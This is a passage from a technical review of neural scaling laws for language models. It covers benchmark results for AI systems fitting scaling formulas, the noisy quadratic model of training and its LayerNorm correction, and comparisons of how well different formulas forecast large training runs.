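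*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to that benchmark, has 30 problems, chosen from 127, that cover pretraining loss, task scores, image models and protein models. Eight AI systems each had to write a formula and predict held-out runs larger than those they could fit. They received all the smaller runs for free in one setting and had to buy them in the other, at a price based on the compute each run had used. The table gives the median $R^2$ for a reference additive power law and some of the systems. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average of the held-out runs.

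| System | All data given | Data bought | Median share of the full cost spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference additive power law | 0.455 | – | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 8% |

With all the data, the eight systems had median scores between 0.72 and 0.75, well above the reference. However, the comparison favors them because Meng and colleagues kept only problems on which the reference law scored 0.8 or less. The result shows that AI systems can find better formulas where the standard one fails, but it doesn't measure how often the standard one fails.

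All of the systems did worse when they had to buy their data. The share of attempts that predicted no better than the average, or produced no valid answer, rose from 11% to 32%. This happened because most systems preferred cheap runs, which left out conditions that mattered at larger scale. The buying procedure itself did not cause the decline, since attempts that bought every run did about as well as those that got the data for free.

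In one problem, the task was to predict how the error of 22 kinds of image model falls with more training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran a full series of eight runs for each of four kinds that needed little compute, but only two very short runs for each of 14 others. It then assumed that one exponent, 0.05, applied to all 22. The held-out runs used up to 1,000 times as much data as the short ones, and the $R^2$ was −10.8. The 14 kinds with only two runs accounted for 96% of the squared error. A few longer runs of those kinds could have shown that the shared exponent was wrong.

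To separate the choice of data from the choice of formula, Meng and colleagues also fitted the same additive law to runs picked by simple rules. With 2% of the full compute budget, picking the runs that used the least compute in every group gave a median $R^2$ of −1.46. Going through the groups in the same order but picking both low-compute and high-compute runs from each raised the median to about zero.

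## A formula derived from a model of training: the noisy quadratic system

Researchers found most of the formulas so far by looking for a curve that matched measured losses. A formula can also come from a simplified model of training. The researcher calculates the loss in this model after a given number of updates, then fits the resulting expression to real runs. The constants in the expression represent quantities such as the noise in each update. If the model resembles real training closely enough, the formula should stay accurate outside the fitted range, because the same process produces both small and large losses.

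Li and Maddison's ICML 2026 paper is the most direct test of this idea for language models. Their formula, the noisy quadratic system, fit small runs less closely than the additive formula but predicted large runs much better.

### Linear regression as a model of scaling

The idea started with linear regression, a much simpler learner that predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. Training adjusts the weights. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a version with a huge number of features whose importance falls off as a power law. Feature $n$ has variance proportional to $n^{-q}$ and accounts for a share of the target proportional to $n^{-p}$. The learner receives only $N$ random mixtures of the features and has one weight for each mixture, so $N$ represents model size.

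Theorists split the expected error of such a learner into a sum of four parts. The irreducible error is noise in the targets, which no learner can predict. The approximation error comes from having only $N$ weights. The bias is the error from what the average run has not yet learned. The variance is the extra error from each run seeing a different random sample of examples and so ending with slightly different weights.

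A rough argument shows why two of these parts are power laws. Suppose that $N$ weights are enough to capture the $N$ most important features. The error from all the others is then

$$\sum_{n > N} n^{-p} \approx \frac{N^{-(p-1)}}{p-1}.$$

Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small way in the direction that lowers the error, learns a feature at a speed proportional to its variance. Feature $n$ therefore takes a time proportional to $n^q$. After $t$ updates the learner has roughly the first $t^{1/q}$ features, and the same sum, started from there, gives an error proportional to $t^{-(p-1)/q}$. If every update uses the same amount of fresh data, $t$ is proportional to $D$. The result is the Chinchilla formula with

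$$\alpha = p - 1, \qquad \beta = \frac{p-1}{q}.$$

A large $p$ means useful features soon run out, and a large $q$ means each one takes much longer to learn than the last. Since $\alpha/\beta = q$, the best model size grows as $C^{1/(1+q)}$. The original Chinchilla exponents correspond to $p = 1.34$ and $q = 1.19$, which give the familiar size exponent of 0.46.

Still, regression is only an analogy, because its features are fixed and a neural network's features change as it trains. Bordelon and colleagues measured $p$ and $q$ for an image classifier and correctly predicted how loss would fall with compute in a linearized version that kept its initial features frozen. The ordinary network's loss followed a substantially different and better curve.

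### Why the variance can go unnoticed

The Chinchilla formula has counterparts for the first three parts but not for the variance. This omission is odd because textbook theory predicts that variance grows with the number of weights, so beyond some size, a bigger model should do worse.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, explained how the variance can disappear from view. They assumed a single pass through the data and a learning rate that shrinks geometrically, and in their main theorem $p$ equals $q$. Leaving out logarithms, they proved that the variance is then of order

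$$\frac{\min(N,\; D^{1/q})}{D}.$$

When $N$ is smaller than $D^{1/q}$, $D$ exceeds $N^q$, so the variance $N/D$ is less than the approximation error, which is of size $N^{-(q-1)}$. When $D^{1/q}$ is smaller, the variance is $D^{-(q-1)/q}$. This is the same power of $D$ as the bias, so a fit to measured losses would include the variance in the data term. The variance does not appear as a separate term in either case. Lin and colleagues checked this by simulating the regression and fitting the additive formula to the results. For $q = 1.5$, the theory gives exponents of 0.5 and 0.33, and the fit gave 0.54 and 0.34.

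The result depends on the shrinking learning rate. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, kept the rate constant and found that noise can matter a good deal. Up to constant factors, their loss after $K$ updates is

$$K^{-\sigma_1} + N^{-\tau_1} + N^{-\tau_2} K^{-\sigma_2} + K^{-\sigma_3}.$$

The first two terms are Chinchilla's. The third arises because the random mixing spreads a little of each important feature over many directions that are slow to learn, and the fourth is noise from choosing examples at random. Paquette and colleagues found four phases, depending on how fast the features and the target fall off. In two of them, noise slows training and helps determine the best model size. The two-term formula gives the right compute-optimal exponents in only one part of one phase.

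(The third term has the form of the product term that Videau and colleagues rejected, but with a positive coefficient. A formula that holds only up to constant factors doesn't settle the sign of the interaction, though.)

Theory therefore offers several formulas, and a developer cannot easily tell which phase a language model is in. Measuring exponents may not help much, because Paquette and colleagues found that theirs were still changing at the largest sizes they could simulate in a day on one A100 processor. Li and Maddison avoid the problem by evaluating the sums numerically instead of simplifying them, and the fitted constants determine how much the noise matters.

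### Building the formula

Li and Maddison took their treatment of noise from *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019). Here, unlike in earlier formulas, $B$ is the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update, and $K$ is the number of updates. A run uses $D = B \times K \times \text{sequence length}$ tokens, so two runs with the same $N$ and $D$ can still differ in $B$ and $K$.

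The model of training has a bowl-shaped loss surface. With suitable coordinates, the loss is

$$\ell(w) = E + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda_n (w_n - w_n^*)^2,$$

where $w_n^*$ is the best position along direction $n$ and the curvature $\lambda_n$ measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. The directions are in order, with the steepest first.

A model with $N$ parameters trains the first $N$ directions and leaves the rest where they started. This assumption replaces the random mixtures of the regression model and lets larger models reach a lower loss. The version by Zhang and colleagues had no untrained directions, so a larger $N$ only added error. As a result, it could not predict the loss of a larger model, though it could explain the effects of batch size.

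Write $e_n$ for the distance $w_n - w_n^*$. With learning rate $\gamma$, one update changes it to

$$e_n \leftarrow (1 - \gamma\lambda_n)\,e_n + \gamma\,\xi_n,$$

where $\xi_n$ is random noise with mean zero. Each update shrinks the distance by a fixed proportion, more along steep directions than flat ones, and then adds a random kick. The kick is there because a batch gives only an estimate of the true gradient. Averaging over more sequences improves the estimate, so the variance of $\xi_n$ is proportional to $1/B$. Squaring and averaging both sides gives the expected squared distance after one update:

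$$\mathbb{E}[e_n^2] \leftarrow (1-\gamma\lambda_n)^2\,\mathbb{E}[e_n^2] + \gamma^2\,\text{Var}(\xi_n).$$

To turn this into a formula with only a few constants, Li and Maddison assume three power laws. Before training, direction $n$ contributes $P/n^p$ to the loss. Its curvature falls as $n^{-q}$, and the variance of its noise falls as $n^{-r}$. Zhang and colleagues had tied the noise to the curvature by using the same exponent for both, while Li and Maddison let $r$ vary freely. Applying the update $K$ times and adding up all the directions gives

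$$L(N,B,K) = E + \sum_{n=N+1}^{\infty}\frac{P}{n^p} + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{P}{n^p}\left(1-\frac{Q}{n^q}\right)^{2K} + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{QR}{B\,n^{q+r}}\left(1-\frac{Q}{n^q}\right)^{2K-2k}.$$

The four terms are the irreducible, approximation, bias and variance errors, in that order. There are seven constants to fit:

| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $E$ | Irreducible loss |
| $P$ | Loss from the first direction before training |
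| $p$ | How quickly that loss falls from one direction to the next (must exceed 1, or the total is infinite) |
| $Q$ | Learning rate times curvature in the first direction |
| $q$ | How quickly the curvature falls |
| $R$ | Size of the noise, including a factor of the learning rate |
| $r$ | How quickly the noise falls |

The learning rate needs no constant of its own because changing it has the same effect as rescaling $Q$ and $R$.

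### What the formula implies

The double sum is easier to read after summing over $k$, which is a geometric series. Let $s_n = (1 - Q/n^q)^{2K}$. A trained direction then contributes

$$s_n\,\frac{P}{n^p} + (1 - s_n)\,\frac{R}{B\,n^r\,(2 - Q/n^q)}$$

to the loss. It begins at $P/n^p$ and moves towards a noise floor, with $s_n$ the fraction of the way still to go. More updates bring it closer to the floor, and a bigger batch lowers the floor itself.

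As an invented example, take $Q = 0.5$ and $q = 1$. The values of $s_n$ are:

| Direction | After 100 updates | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Ten times as many updates reach ten times as many directions, or would reach a hundred times as many if $q$ were 0.5. After 1,000 updates, training has made little progress along direction 10,000, so a model with 10,000 parameters would be only slightly better than one with 5,000.

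This example also shows that a plain sum counts some of the loss twice. Ignoring noise, the loss above $E$ comes from directions that are either outside the model or inside it but not yet learned. The additive formula has one term for directions outside the model and another for all directions that training has not reached, including those outside the model. The true total behaves more like the larger of the two terms than like their sum. Li and Maddison prove that without the variance their formula follows the same power laws as Chinchilla's for large runs, but the two can differ considerably where size and training limit the loss about equally.

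The formula therefore has an interaction between size and training built in. Adding one more direction lowers the loss by

$$(1 - s_N)\left(\frac{P}{N^p} - \frac{R}{B\,N^r\,(2 - Q/N^q)}\right).$$

If the direction starts above its noise floor, this gain increases with the number of updates, so extra parameters help more in a longer run. Videau and colleagues measured an interaction with this sign on the Farseer grid and needed an extra exponent to represent it. If the direction starts below its floor, training it raises the loss, which is the harm that textbook theory predicts from excess variance.

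The quadratic formula also has a ceiling, since the loss with no updates is $E + P\sum_n n^{-p}$, a finite number. Bryant and Liu had to add a ceiling to their formula by hand, but they could set it to the loss of random guessing. The quadratic formula's ceiling need not equal that value.

### The correction for LayerNorm

This formula did not fit well at small batch sizes, and Li and Maddison traced the problem to LayerNorm, which rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers to a standard size. Doubling all the weights that feed into LayerNorm leaves its output unchanged but halves the gradient. A step of a given length also turns the doubled weight vector $w$ through only half the angle, so the effective learning rate falls to a quarter. In general, the effective learning rate is proportional to $1/\lVert w \rVert^2$, a rule that Li and Maddison took from a 2017 paper by van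 Laarhoven.

Small batches make this effect stronger because their noisier updates push the weights further out. The correction periodically resets the learning rate to

$$\gamma_k = \gamma_{\text{init}} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert w^{(0)}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert w^{(k)}\rVert^2}.$$

The seven constants determine how the expected size of the weights changes during training. Its starting value is an eighth constant, $s = \mathbb{E}\lVert w^{(0)}\rVert^2$. In the main experiment, Li and Maddison set $s = N \times 0.02^2$ instead of fitting it, because 0.02 is a common standard deviation for the initial weights of a language model. For other cases, they recommend trying a range of values and keeping the one that best matches the small-batch runs in the fitting set. The uncorrected formula was already accurate for large batches.

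The formula is long but quick to compute. The computer adds at most the first 100 terms exactly and replaces the remaining millions with an integral, so the computing time does not grow with $N$ or $K$. Li and Maddison search for the constants from 1,000 starting points, which takes less than five minutes on their hardware. They leave small-batch runs out of the search because their code could not yet calculate how the LayerNorm correction responds to changes in the constants.

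### A worse fit and a better forecast

For the main experiment, Li and Maddison trained language models with up to 2 billion parameters on OpenWebText2. The models were based on Pythia, a public family of language models. To reduce compute, they used a vocabulary of 3,000 tokens and sequences of 128 tokens. They trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute levels, with each level four times the one below. They fitted both formulas to the lowest four levels, which end at about $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, and predicted losses at between $4 \times 10^{18}$ and $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The largest held-out run used about 1,000 times the compute of the largest fitted one.

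They repeated the test with a compute gap of 64, and again with a smaller set of Llama-style models trained on another dataset, LM1B. That set had models of up to half a billion parameters and allowed a gap of only 6, because LM1B does not have enough text for longer runs. The table gives the average Huber loss in units of $10^{-5}$, where lower is better:

| Models and compute gap | Fitted runs, additive | Fitted runs, quadratic | Held-out runs, additive | Held-out runs, quadratic |
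|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-style, 1,024 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| Pythia-style, 64 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama-style, 6 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

Most of these errors are probably well above the Huber threshold of 0.001, so a value of 1 in the table corresponds to an average error of about 1%. In the first row, the additive formula has an average error of less than 1% on the fitted runs and about 9% on the held-out runs, compared with nearly 3% and about 2.5% for the quadratic formula. A researcher who compared only the fits would choose the additive formula and get a forecast with more than three times the error.

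Despite having more constants, the formula did not show the small error on fitted runs and large error elsewhere that overfitting would cause. Its predictions also changed little when Li and Maddison refitted it 100 times, each time to a random half of the runs.

The advantage is smaller when measured by squared error. For the first row, the mean squared errors that Li and Maddison report give an RMSE$_{\log}$ of 0.095 for the additive formula and 0.047 for the noisy quadratic system, a factor of two instead of more than three. Some of the noisy quadratic system's errors must therefore be much larger than its average error.

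The quadratic formula's advantage also depends on how far the forecast extrapolates. Li and Maddison widened the gap by progressively removing the runs that used the most compute from the fitting set. The additive formula predicted about as well as the quadratic one up to a gap of about 20, but was much worse by 100. The quadratic formula's error stayed about the same up to a gap of roughly 4,000, where only three levels of compute remained in the fit. For a forecast over a single order of magnitude, these results give a developer little reason to switch, even with the quadratic formula's small advantage in the Llama test at a gap of 6.

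Li and Maddison fitted both formulas to the runs with varying model size, but they also fitted the quadratic formula to runs with varying batch size. This was less unfair than it sounds, because the additive formula doesn't include batch size, and adding those runs to its fit raised its error on the held-out runs from 9.0 to 11.8. Replacing the usual search method with another common one raised the additive formula's error from 9.0 to 10.6.

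The small scale of the experiment is a bigger reservation. A gap of 1,000 is very wide, but the largest fitted run used less than a twentieth of the compute of the smallest run on the Farseer grid, and the largest held-out run used about a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. Some of the models had only a few hundred thousand parameters. Bryant and Liu found that the additive formula does badly on runs that have barely begun to learn, so part of its 9% error may come from starting at such low compute. Li and Maddison also tested the additive formula on the much larger original Chinchilla runs, but they don't report how their own formula does on them. Nor did they compare it with the Skaling law or any other formula with an interaction, so their results alone can't show whether the advantage comes from the mechanism.

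### Batch size and joint limits

The additive formula predicts the same loss for every batch size at fixed $N$ and $D$. In the quadratic formula, doubling the batch size at fixed $D$ halves both the noise floor and the number of updates, so each direction has less time to approach that floor. Very small batches therefore leave too much noise, and very large ones leave too much bias.

Li and Maddison tested these predictions on models of 10 and 100 million parameters. They fitted the formula to the shorter runs at each size and held out the longest, which used roughly 4 to 16 times the compute of the largest run in the main fit. The average Huber loss was 5.6, compared with 9.8 for the additive formula. The difference in RMSE$_{\log}$ was proportionally larger, 0.06 against 0.17, because the additive formula predicts poorly at extreme batch sizes. Neither formula did well on the Llama-style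 models, where the Huber losses were nearly equal, at 8.2 and 8.7.

The formula also reproduces some patterns that other groups had found by experiment. For example, the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save little training time, grows with the amount of training data but hardly changes with model size when the amount of data is fixed.

Including $B$ and $K$ is useful because developers often face limits on more than compute. Li and Maddison consider three, each combined with a fixed compute budget $C = 6NBK \times 128$:

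| Limit | Rough measure | What it means at fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | $NK \le T$ | $B$ must be at least $C/(768\,T)$ |
| Memory | $BN \le M$ | $K$ must be at least $C/(768\,M)$ |
| Data | $128\,BK \le D$ | $N$ must be at least $C/(6D)$ |

The additive formula can handle only the last of these. With the quadratic formula, a developer calculates the loss for every allowed combination on a grid and picks the lowest. Li and Maddison did this for a budget of $2.36 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and in all three cases the chosen combination was close to the best one they found by training models. This was an easier test than the forecasts because the fitted runs used up to $1.47 \times 10^{17}$ operations, more than half the target budget.

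### How quadratic is real training?

A real language model's loss is not a simple quadratic function of its parameters. The basic formula also assumes plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate, whereas the runs in the main experiment used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and a learning rate that fell over the run. The fitted constants have to compensate for this difference, so they change when the optimiser and schedule do.

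Two recent studies tested the quadratic picture directly. In one, *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and saved it after every tenth of the run. From each saved point, they continued training on a quadratic approximation of the loss instead of the real loss, and measured how long the approximation predicted the true fall in loss to within 10%. From the halfway point, it stayed that accurate for at most 1.9% of the token budget. From the 90% point, it did so for between 8.4% and 10% of the budget, and 10% was the most they tested. Li and Maddison's assumption that one quadratic describes the whole run is therefore false, though their forecasts suggest that it can still be useful.

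The same study supports one of the power laws and casts doubt on another. Meterez and colleagues found that the smaller curvatures followed a power law over the range they could measure, with an exponent of about 1 at every batch size. However, they estimated that the source exponent, which describes how the remaining error is spread over the directions, is below 1. This conflicts with the common assumption that the errors have a finite sum. Li and Maddison make such an assumption by requiring $p > 1$. The errors may fall faster beyond the measurable range, but nobody has shown that.

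Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found that the real loss surface always curved downwards along some directions in models of up to 787 million parameters. On a quadratic surface, each update along such a direction multiplies the distance from the stationary point by $1 + \gamma\lvert\lambda\rvert$, so the approximation diverges at any learning rate, while real training remains stable. Li and Maddison assume that every curvature is positive, and Meterez and colleagues dropped the part of the curvature that can be negative. The downward curvature was much weaker than the strongest upward curvature, which may be why leaving it out does not ruin the predictions.

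The formula is less accurate at predicting the effect of changes in learning rate. Since the rate is a factor in both $Q$ and $R$, the formula should be able to predict the effect of a new rate without refitting, but in initial experiments, Li and Maddison found that its predicted loss changed more than the real loss did. They leave open whether the formula can predict how learning rate and batch size interact, or how the best rate changes with model size and the length of training.

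Cai and colleagues' results suggest a reason. Even after they corrected for negative curvature, their quadratic approximation was stable at the learning rate in use but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, whereas real training hardly changed at the higher rate.

Quadratic models may still be useful for choosing learning rates. Sham Kakade of Harvard's Kempner Institute argued for them in an invited talk at the same conference. According to the institute's own account, *Kempner Institute Co-Director’s ICML Plenary Showcases Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort* (Lang, 2026), its researchers have used a simple quadratic model to predict the effects of learning rate, batch size and momentum in large training runs. But developers who use Li and Maddison's version still have to choose the learning rate by other means, and a fit made at one rate may not hold at another.

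## Does a closer fit to small runs give a better forecast of large ones?

Let $x$ be the compute of a training run divided by that of the smallest run in a set, and suppose the true loss is $1.8 + 0.6\,x^{-0.155}$. A researcher who assumes a pure power law, with no irreducible loss, and fits it to the runs at $x = 1$ and $x = 100$ gets $2.4\,x^{-0.0296}$.

| $x$ | True loss | Pure power law | Error |
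|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.400 | 2.400 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.220 | 2.242 | +1.0% |
| 100 | 2.094 | 2.094 | 0 |
| 200 | 2.064 | 2.051 | −0.6% |
| 500 | 2.029 | 1.996 | −1.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.944 | 1.827 | −6.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.870 | 1.594 | −14.8% |

Between the two matched runs, the wrong curve is within about 1% of the true loss, and at five times the compute of the largest fitted run it is still within 2%. But at $x = 1{,}000{,}000$ it gives 1.59, when the true loss is 1.87.

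The error here comes from the formula's structure, which lacks a constant for the floor, so more runs between $x = 1$ and $x = 100$ would show the 1% bulge in the middle but would not correct the forecast.

Overfitting can spoil a forecast even when the formula is right. Suppose the researcher switches to a power law with a floor, which has three constants, and fits it to three runs, at $x = 1$, 10 and 100. The curve passes through all three points exactly, so a chance error in any one run changes the constants. If chance makes the middle loss 0.5% too high, the fitted floor drops from 1.80 to 1.50, and the forecast for $x = 1{,}000{,}000$ drops from 1.87 to 1.76. If chance makes it 0.5% too low, the floor rises to 1.92 and the forecast to 1.94. With thirty runs, these errors would mostly average out, but a formula with more constants would need even more runs.

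Run-to-run noise also affects the large run being predicted. Two runs that differ only in their random seed end at slightly different losses, so even the true curve would miss the large run's loss by about that much.

On real data, these problems allow very different forecasts. For each of the four published datasets they used, Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for constants that fitted at least as well as the usual additive fit, and compared the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the two forecasts by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this range comes from poor optimisation. But on artificial data, where they could guarantee that both fits were within 1% of the minimum penalty, the factor was still 75.

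### Judging formulas by their forecasts

Early papers on scaling mostly reported whichever constants fitted best. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued that researchers should check them by extrapolation instead. Their main example is an image classifier that saw more and more training images, and whose error rate they measured on a separate recognition task. A power law with a floor fitted the results up to 500 million images almost equally well with any exponent from 0.24 to 0.40. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions between one and two billion images. (Since they found the 0.40 by looking at the larger runs, its error there is not a fair estimate of how well it would predict still larger ones.)

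They also proposed a formula of their own, M4, designed for data that includes runs that have barely begun to learn. It starts as a weighted average of $L_0$, the loss of random guessing, and the floor $E$. The weight on $L_0$ shrinks as $x$ grows:

$$L = \frac{g}{1+g}\,L_0 + \frac{1}{1+g}\,E, \qquad g = b\,x^{-c}$$

Rearranging gives $(L - E)/(L_0 - L) = b\,x^{-c}$. This curve has a floor and a ceiling, but it does not include the ordinary power law with a floor as a special case. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore added an exponent to the denominator:

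$$\frac{L - E}{(L_0 - L)^{s}} = b\,x^{-c}$$

When $s = 0$, the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to the power law with a floor. When $s = 1$, the curve has the same floor and ceiling as the saturating formula that Bryant and Liu proposed later, but with a single input. For most other values of $s$, there is no simple expression for $L$, so a computer has to solve for it. The ceiling has little effect at large $x$, because the departure from a power law shrinks as $x^{-2c}$.

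To check the idea, they trained simple classifiers on an artificial problem with 20% of the labels flipped, so they knew the floor exactly. The power law with a floor was accurate only after they discarded the runs with little data, while M4 was accurate with those runs included.

For language models, adding a ceiling to the power law with a floor, as M4 does, made almost no difference. On five models with 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters, both formulas had errors between about 0.03% and 0.19%, and neither was consistently better. Including the floor mattered much more, since the pure power law's errors were 1.5% to 2.3%, roughly ten times as large.

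Alabdulmohsin and colleagues were right to judge formulas by how well they predict larger held-out runs, but their test was easy. They fitted each formula to the lower half of the range and predicted the upper half, so the largest held-out run had only twice the data of the largest fitted one. In the two-curve example, a formula that is badly wrong far beyond the fitted range is off by only 0.6% at twice the data.

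### How accurate forecasts are in practice

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to them, all with the additive formula. In each family they held out the largest model and predicted its loss from the smaller ones. The best average error they typically obtained was 4%, compared with 18% from assuming that the largest model would do no better than the smaller ones.

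An error of 4% looks high next to the errors of under 1% in other papers. One reason is that the models came from many organisations, which had trained them for purposes other than fitting a curve. Another is that Choshen and colleagues also used losses from partway through each run, before the learning rate had finished falling. Still, including these losses usually improved the forecasts, as long as they left out the start of training. For the OPT and Pythia families, dropping the first 10 billion tokens of each run reduced some errors from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

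Fitting to larger models, which are closer in size to the target, generally gave better forecasts, but the effect was weak and irregular. In Pythia, even a forecast for a model 34 times larger was reliable. A single odd model could reduce accuracy more than distance from the target did. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model made some forecasts worse, and cross-validation on the smaller models did not identify it as the cause. Choshen and colleagues recommend fitting to at least five models, and varying their sizes instead of repeating one size with different seeds.

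They also tried taking the two constants for model size from another model family and fitting only the rest. For OLMo, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% using only one smaller model. It did badly for OPT, where forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when the largest fitted model had 8.7 billion parameters, by 25% when it had 13 billion and by 15% when it had 30 billion.

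Choshen and colleagues cite noise of up to 3.5% between random restarts of the same architecture. They also found no widely adopted model change that its developers had justified with an improvement of less than 4%. From this they conclude that no one should expect or require a scaling law's error to be below about 4%.

That seems too pessimistic for a team that controls its own runs. When Ajroldi and colleagues repeated one small run with five seeds, the losses varied by only about 0.1%. The public runs on repeated text are noisier. Bryant and Liu found 18 combinations of size and data there with more than one run, and the typical spread was 0.027 nats, or roughly 1% of the loss. In three of the 18, the spread was between 0.17 and 0.36 nats, as large as any formula's error on that set. A difference between formula errors of 0.5% and 0.7% can therefore be informative on one set of runs and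 nearly meaningless on a noisier one.

### The widest comparison on shared runs

Bryant and Liu's paper from May 2026 has the widest comparison so far. They fitted their own saturating formula and five others to nine sets of runs. Four of the rivals are the additive formula, M4, a broken power law with two breaks and the nine-constant Farseer formula. The fifth is the Muennighoff formula, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2023 for training on repeated text:

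$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N')^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D')^{\beta}}$$

$D'$ is an effective amount of data. Each further pass over the same text adds less to it than the pass before, so $D'$ approaches a limit. $N'$ is an effective model size, and it levels off similarly once the model exceeds the best size for the available text. The two limits bring the number of constants to seven. Because $N'$ depends on the data, size and data interact in this formula even when no text repeats.

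Five of the sets are published language-model runs: 245 from Chinchilla, 232 combinations of model size and data with repeated text, 35 runs with unusually long training, 238 with a 2020-style schedule, and 400 from Farseer. The table gives the median RMSE$_{\log}$ over 200 resamples for two separate tests, one holding out the tenth of runs that used the most compute and the other holding out the runs with the most data.

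| Formula | Chinchilla | Repeated data | Long training | 2020-style schedule | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.023 / 0.027 | 0.093 / 0.109 | 0.037 / 0.037 | 0.098 / 0.114 | 0.022 / 0.015 |
| Muennighoff | 0.019 / 0.021 | 0.083 / 0.069 | 0.024 / 0.024 | 0.083 / 0.104 | 0.017 / 0.014 |
| M4 | 0.067 / 0.038 | 0.094 / 0.101 | 0.121 / 0.121 | 0.112 / 0.081 | 0.104 / 0.064 |
| Broken, two breaks | 0.067 / 0.038 | 0.095 / 0.103 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.122 / 0.090 | 0.104 / 0.064 |
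| Farseer | 0.015 / 0.013 | 0.098 / 0.092 | 0.037 / 0.037 | 0.084 / 0.101 | 0.007 / 0.007 |
| Saturating | 0.008 / 0.008 | 0.060 / 0.046 | 0.014 / 0.014 | 0.063 / 0.033 | 0.005 / 0.007 |

They trained the other four sets themselves, repeating the training examples many times. One set classifies images of handwritten digits, one classifies small photographs, one predicts fluid flow, and one predicts the next word of simple stories.

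| Formula | Digits | Photographs | Fluid flow | Simple stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.331 / 0.124 | 0.156 / 0.179 | 0.322 / 0.385 | 0.167 / 0.063 |
| Muennighoff | 0.335 / 0.156 | 0.091 / 0.121 | 0.195 / 0.209 | 0.079 / 0.063 |
| M4 | 0.295 / 0.193 | 0.125 / 0.262 | 0.404 / 0.361 | 0.331 / 0.222 |
| Broken, two breaks | 0.308 / 0.173 | 0.138 / 0.283 | 0.411 / 0.368 | 0.336 / 0.221 |
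| Farseer | 1.363 / 1.484 | 0.621 / 0.883 | 0.343 / 0.471 | 0.127 / 0.062 |
| Saturating | 0.127 / 0.137 | 0.083 / 0.078 | 0.169 / 0.171 | 0.183 / 0.056 |

The saturating formula has the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests (once in a near-tie with the Farseer formula), and the runner-up's error is typically 1.5 times as large. The tests are not quite independent. The long-training set has identical errors in both of its tests, evidently because the same four runs used the most compute and the most data.

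The broken power law does better than the additive formula in five of the eighteen tests: the runs that used the most compute for digits and photographs, and the largest datasets for repeated text, the 2020-style schedule and fluid flow. It does worse in the other thirteen, by a factor of two or more in about half of them.

The broken power law has nine constants, but it fits even its own training runs poorly, so overfitting doesn't explain its errors. When Bryant and Liu fitted it to the entire Farseer set, its error was still about 6%, compared with 0.9% for the additive formula. Its errors were the same with one break as with two, and almost identical to those of M4 with the amount of data as its only input. The broken power law therefore seems to have used little beyond the amount of data, although Bryant and Liu describe its input as a combination of size, data and compute. A formula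 that depends only on data has to predict the same loss for models with 100 million and 6 billion parameters trained on the same amount of data, however many breaks it has. The comparison did not include the unified law, which takes several inputs and appeared the same month.

Bryant and Liu also change M4 by fixing $s$ at 1, so their version can't reduce to an ordinary power law with a floor. So neither row is a good test of the formula it is named after.

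In the same paper, Bryant and Liu also report how closely each formula fits when given all the runs. In eight of the nine sets, the formula with the closest fit also best predicted the most expensive runs. On the repeated-text runs, the order of all six formulas was essentially the same for fit and forecast. The ninth set, of simple stories, was the exception. The saturating formula fitted it best (0.076) but came fourth in the forecast, while the Farseer formula fitted it worst (0.261) and came second.

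At short range, a closer fit usually meant a better forecast. This agreement is partly due to the design of the comparison, because the full fits included the high-compute runs and the held-out runs often did not use much more compute than the others. The noisy quadratic system fitted less closely than the additive formula but forecast better, though its advantage was clear only at much wider compute gaps.

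Random cross-validation can be a misleading way to choose a formula, even for short-range forecasts. When Bryant and Liu held out random fifths of the Chinchilla runs, the saturating formula had an average error of 0.028, compared with 0.017 for the additive formula and 0.014 for the Muennighoff formula. Yet the saturating formula was the best at predicting the runs that used the most compute. Its average error was high mainly because of one bad fit, which gave an error of 0.090 on one split. The other four splits averaged around 0.012.

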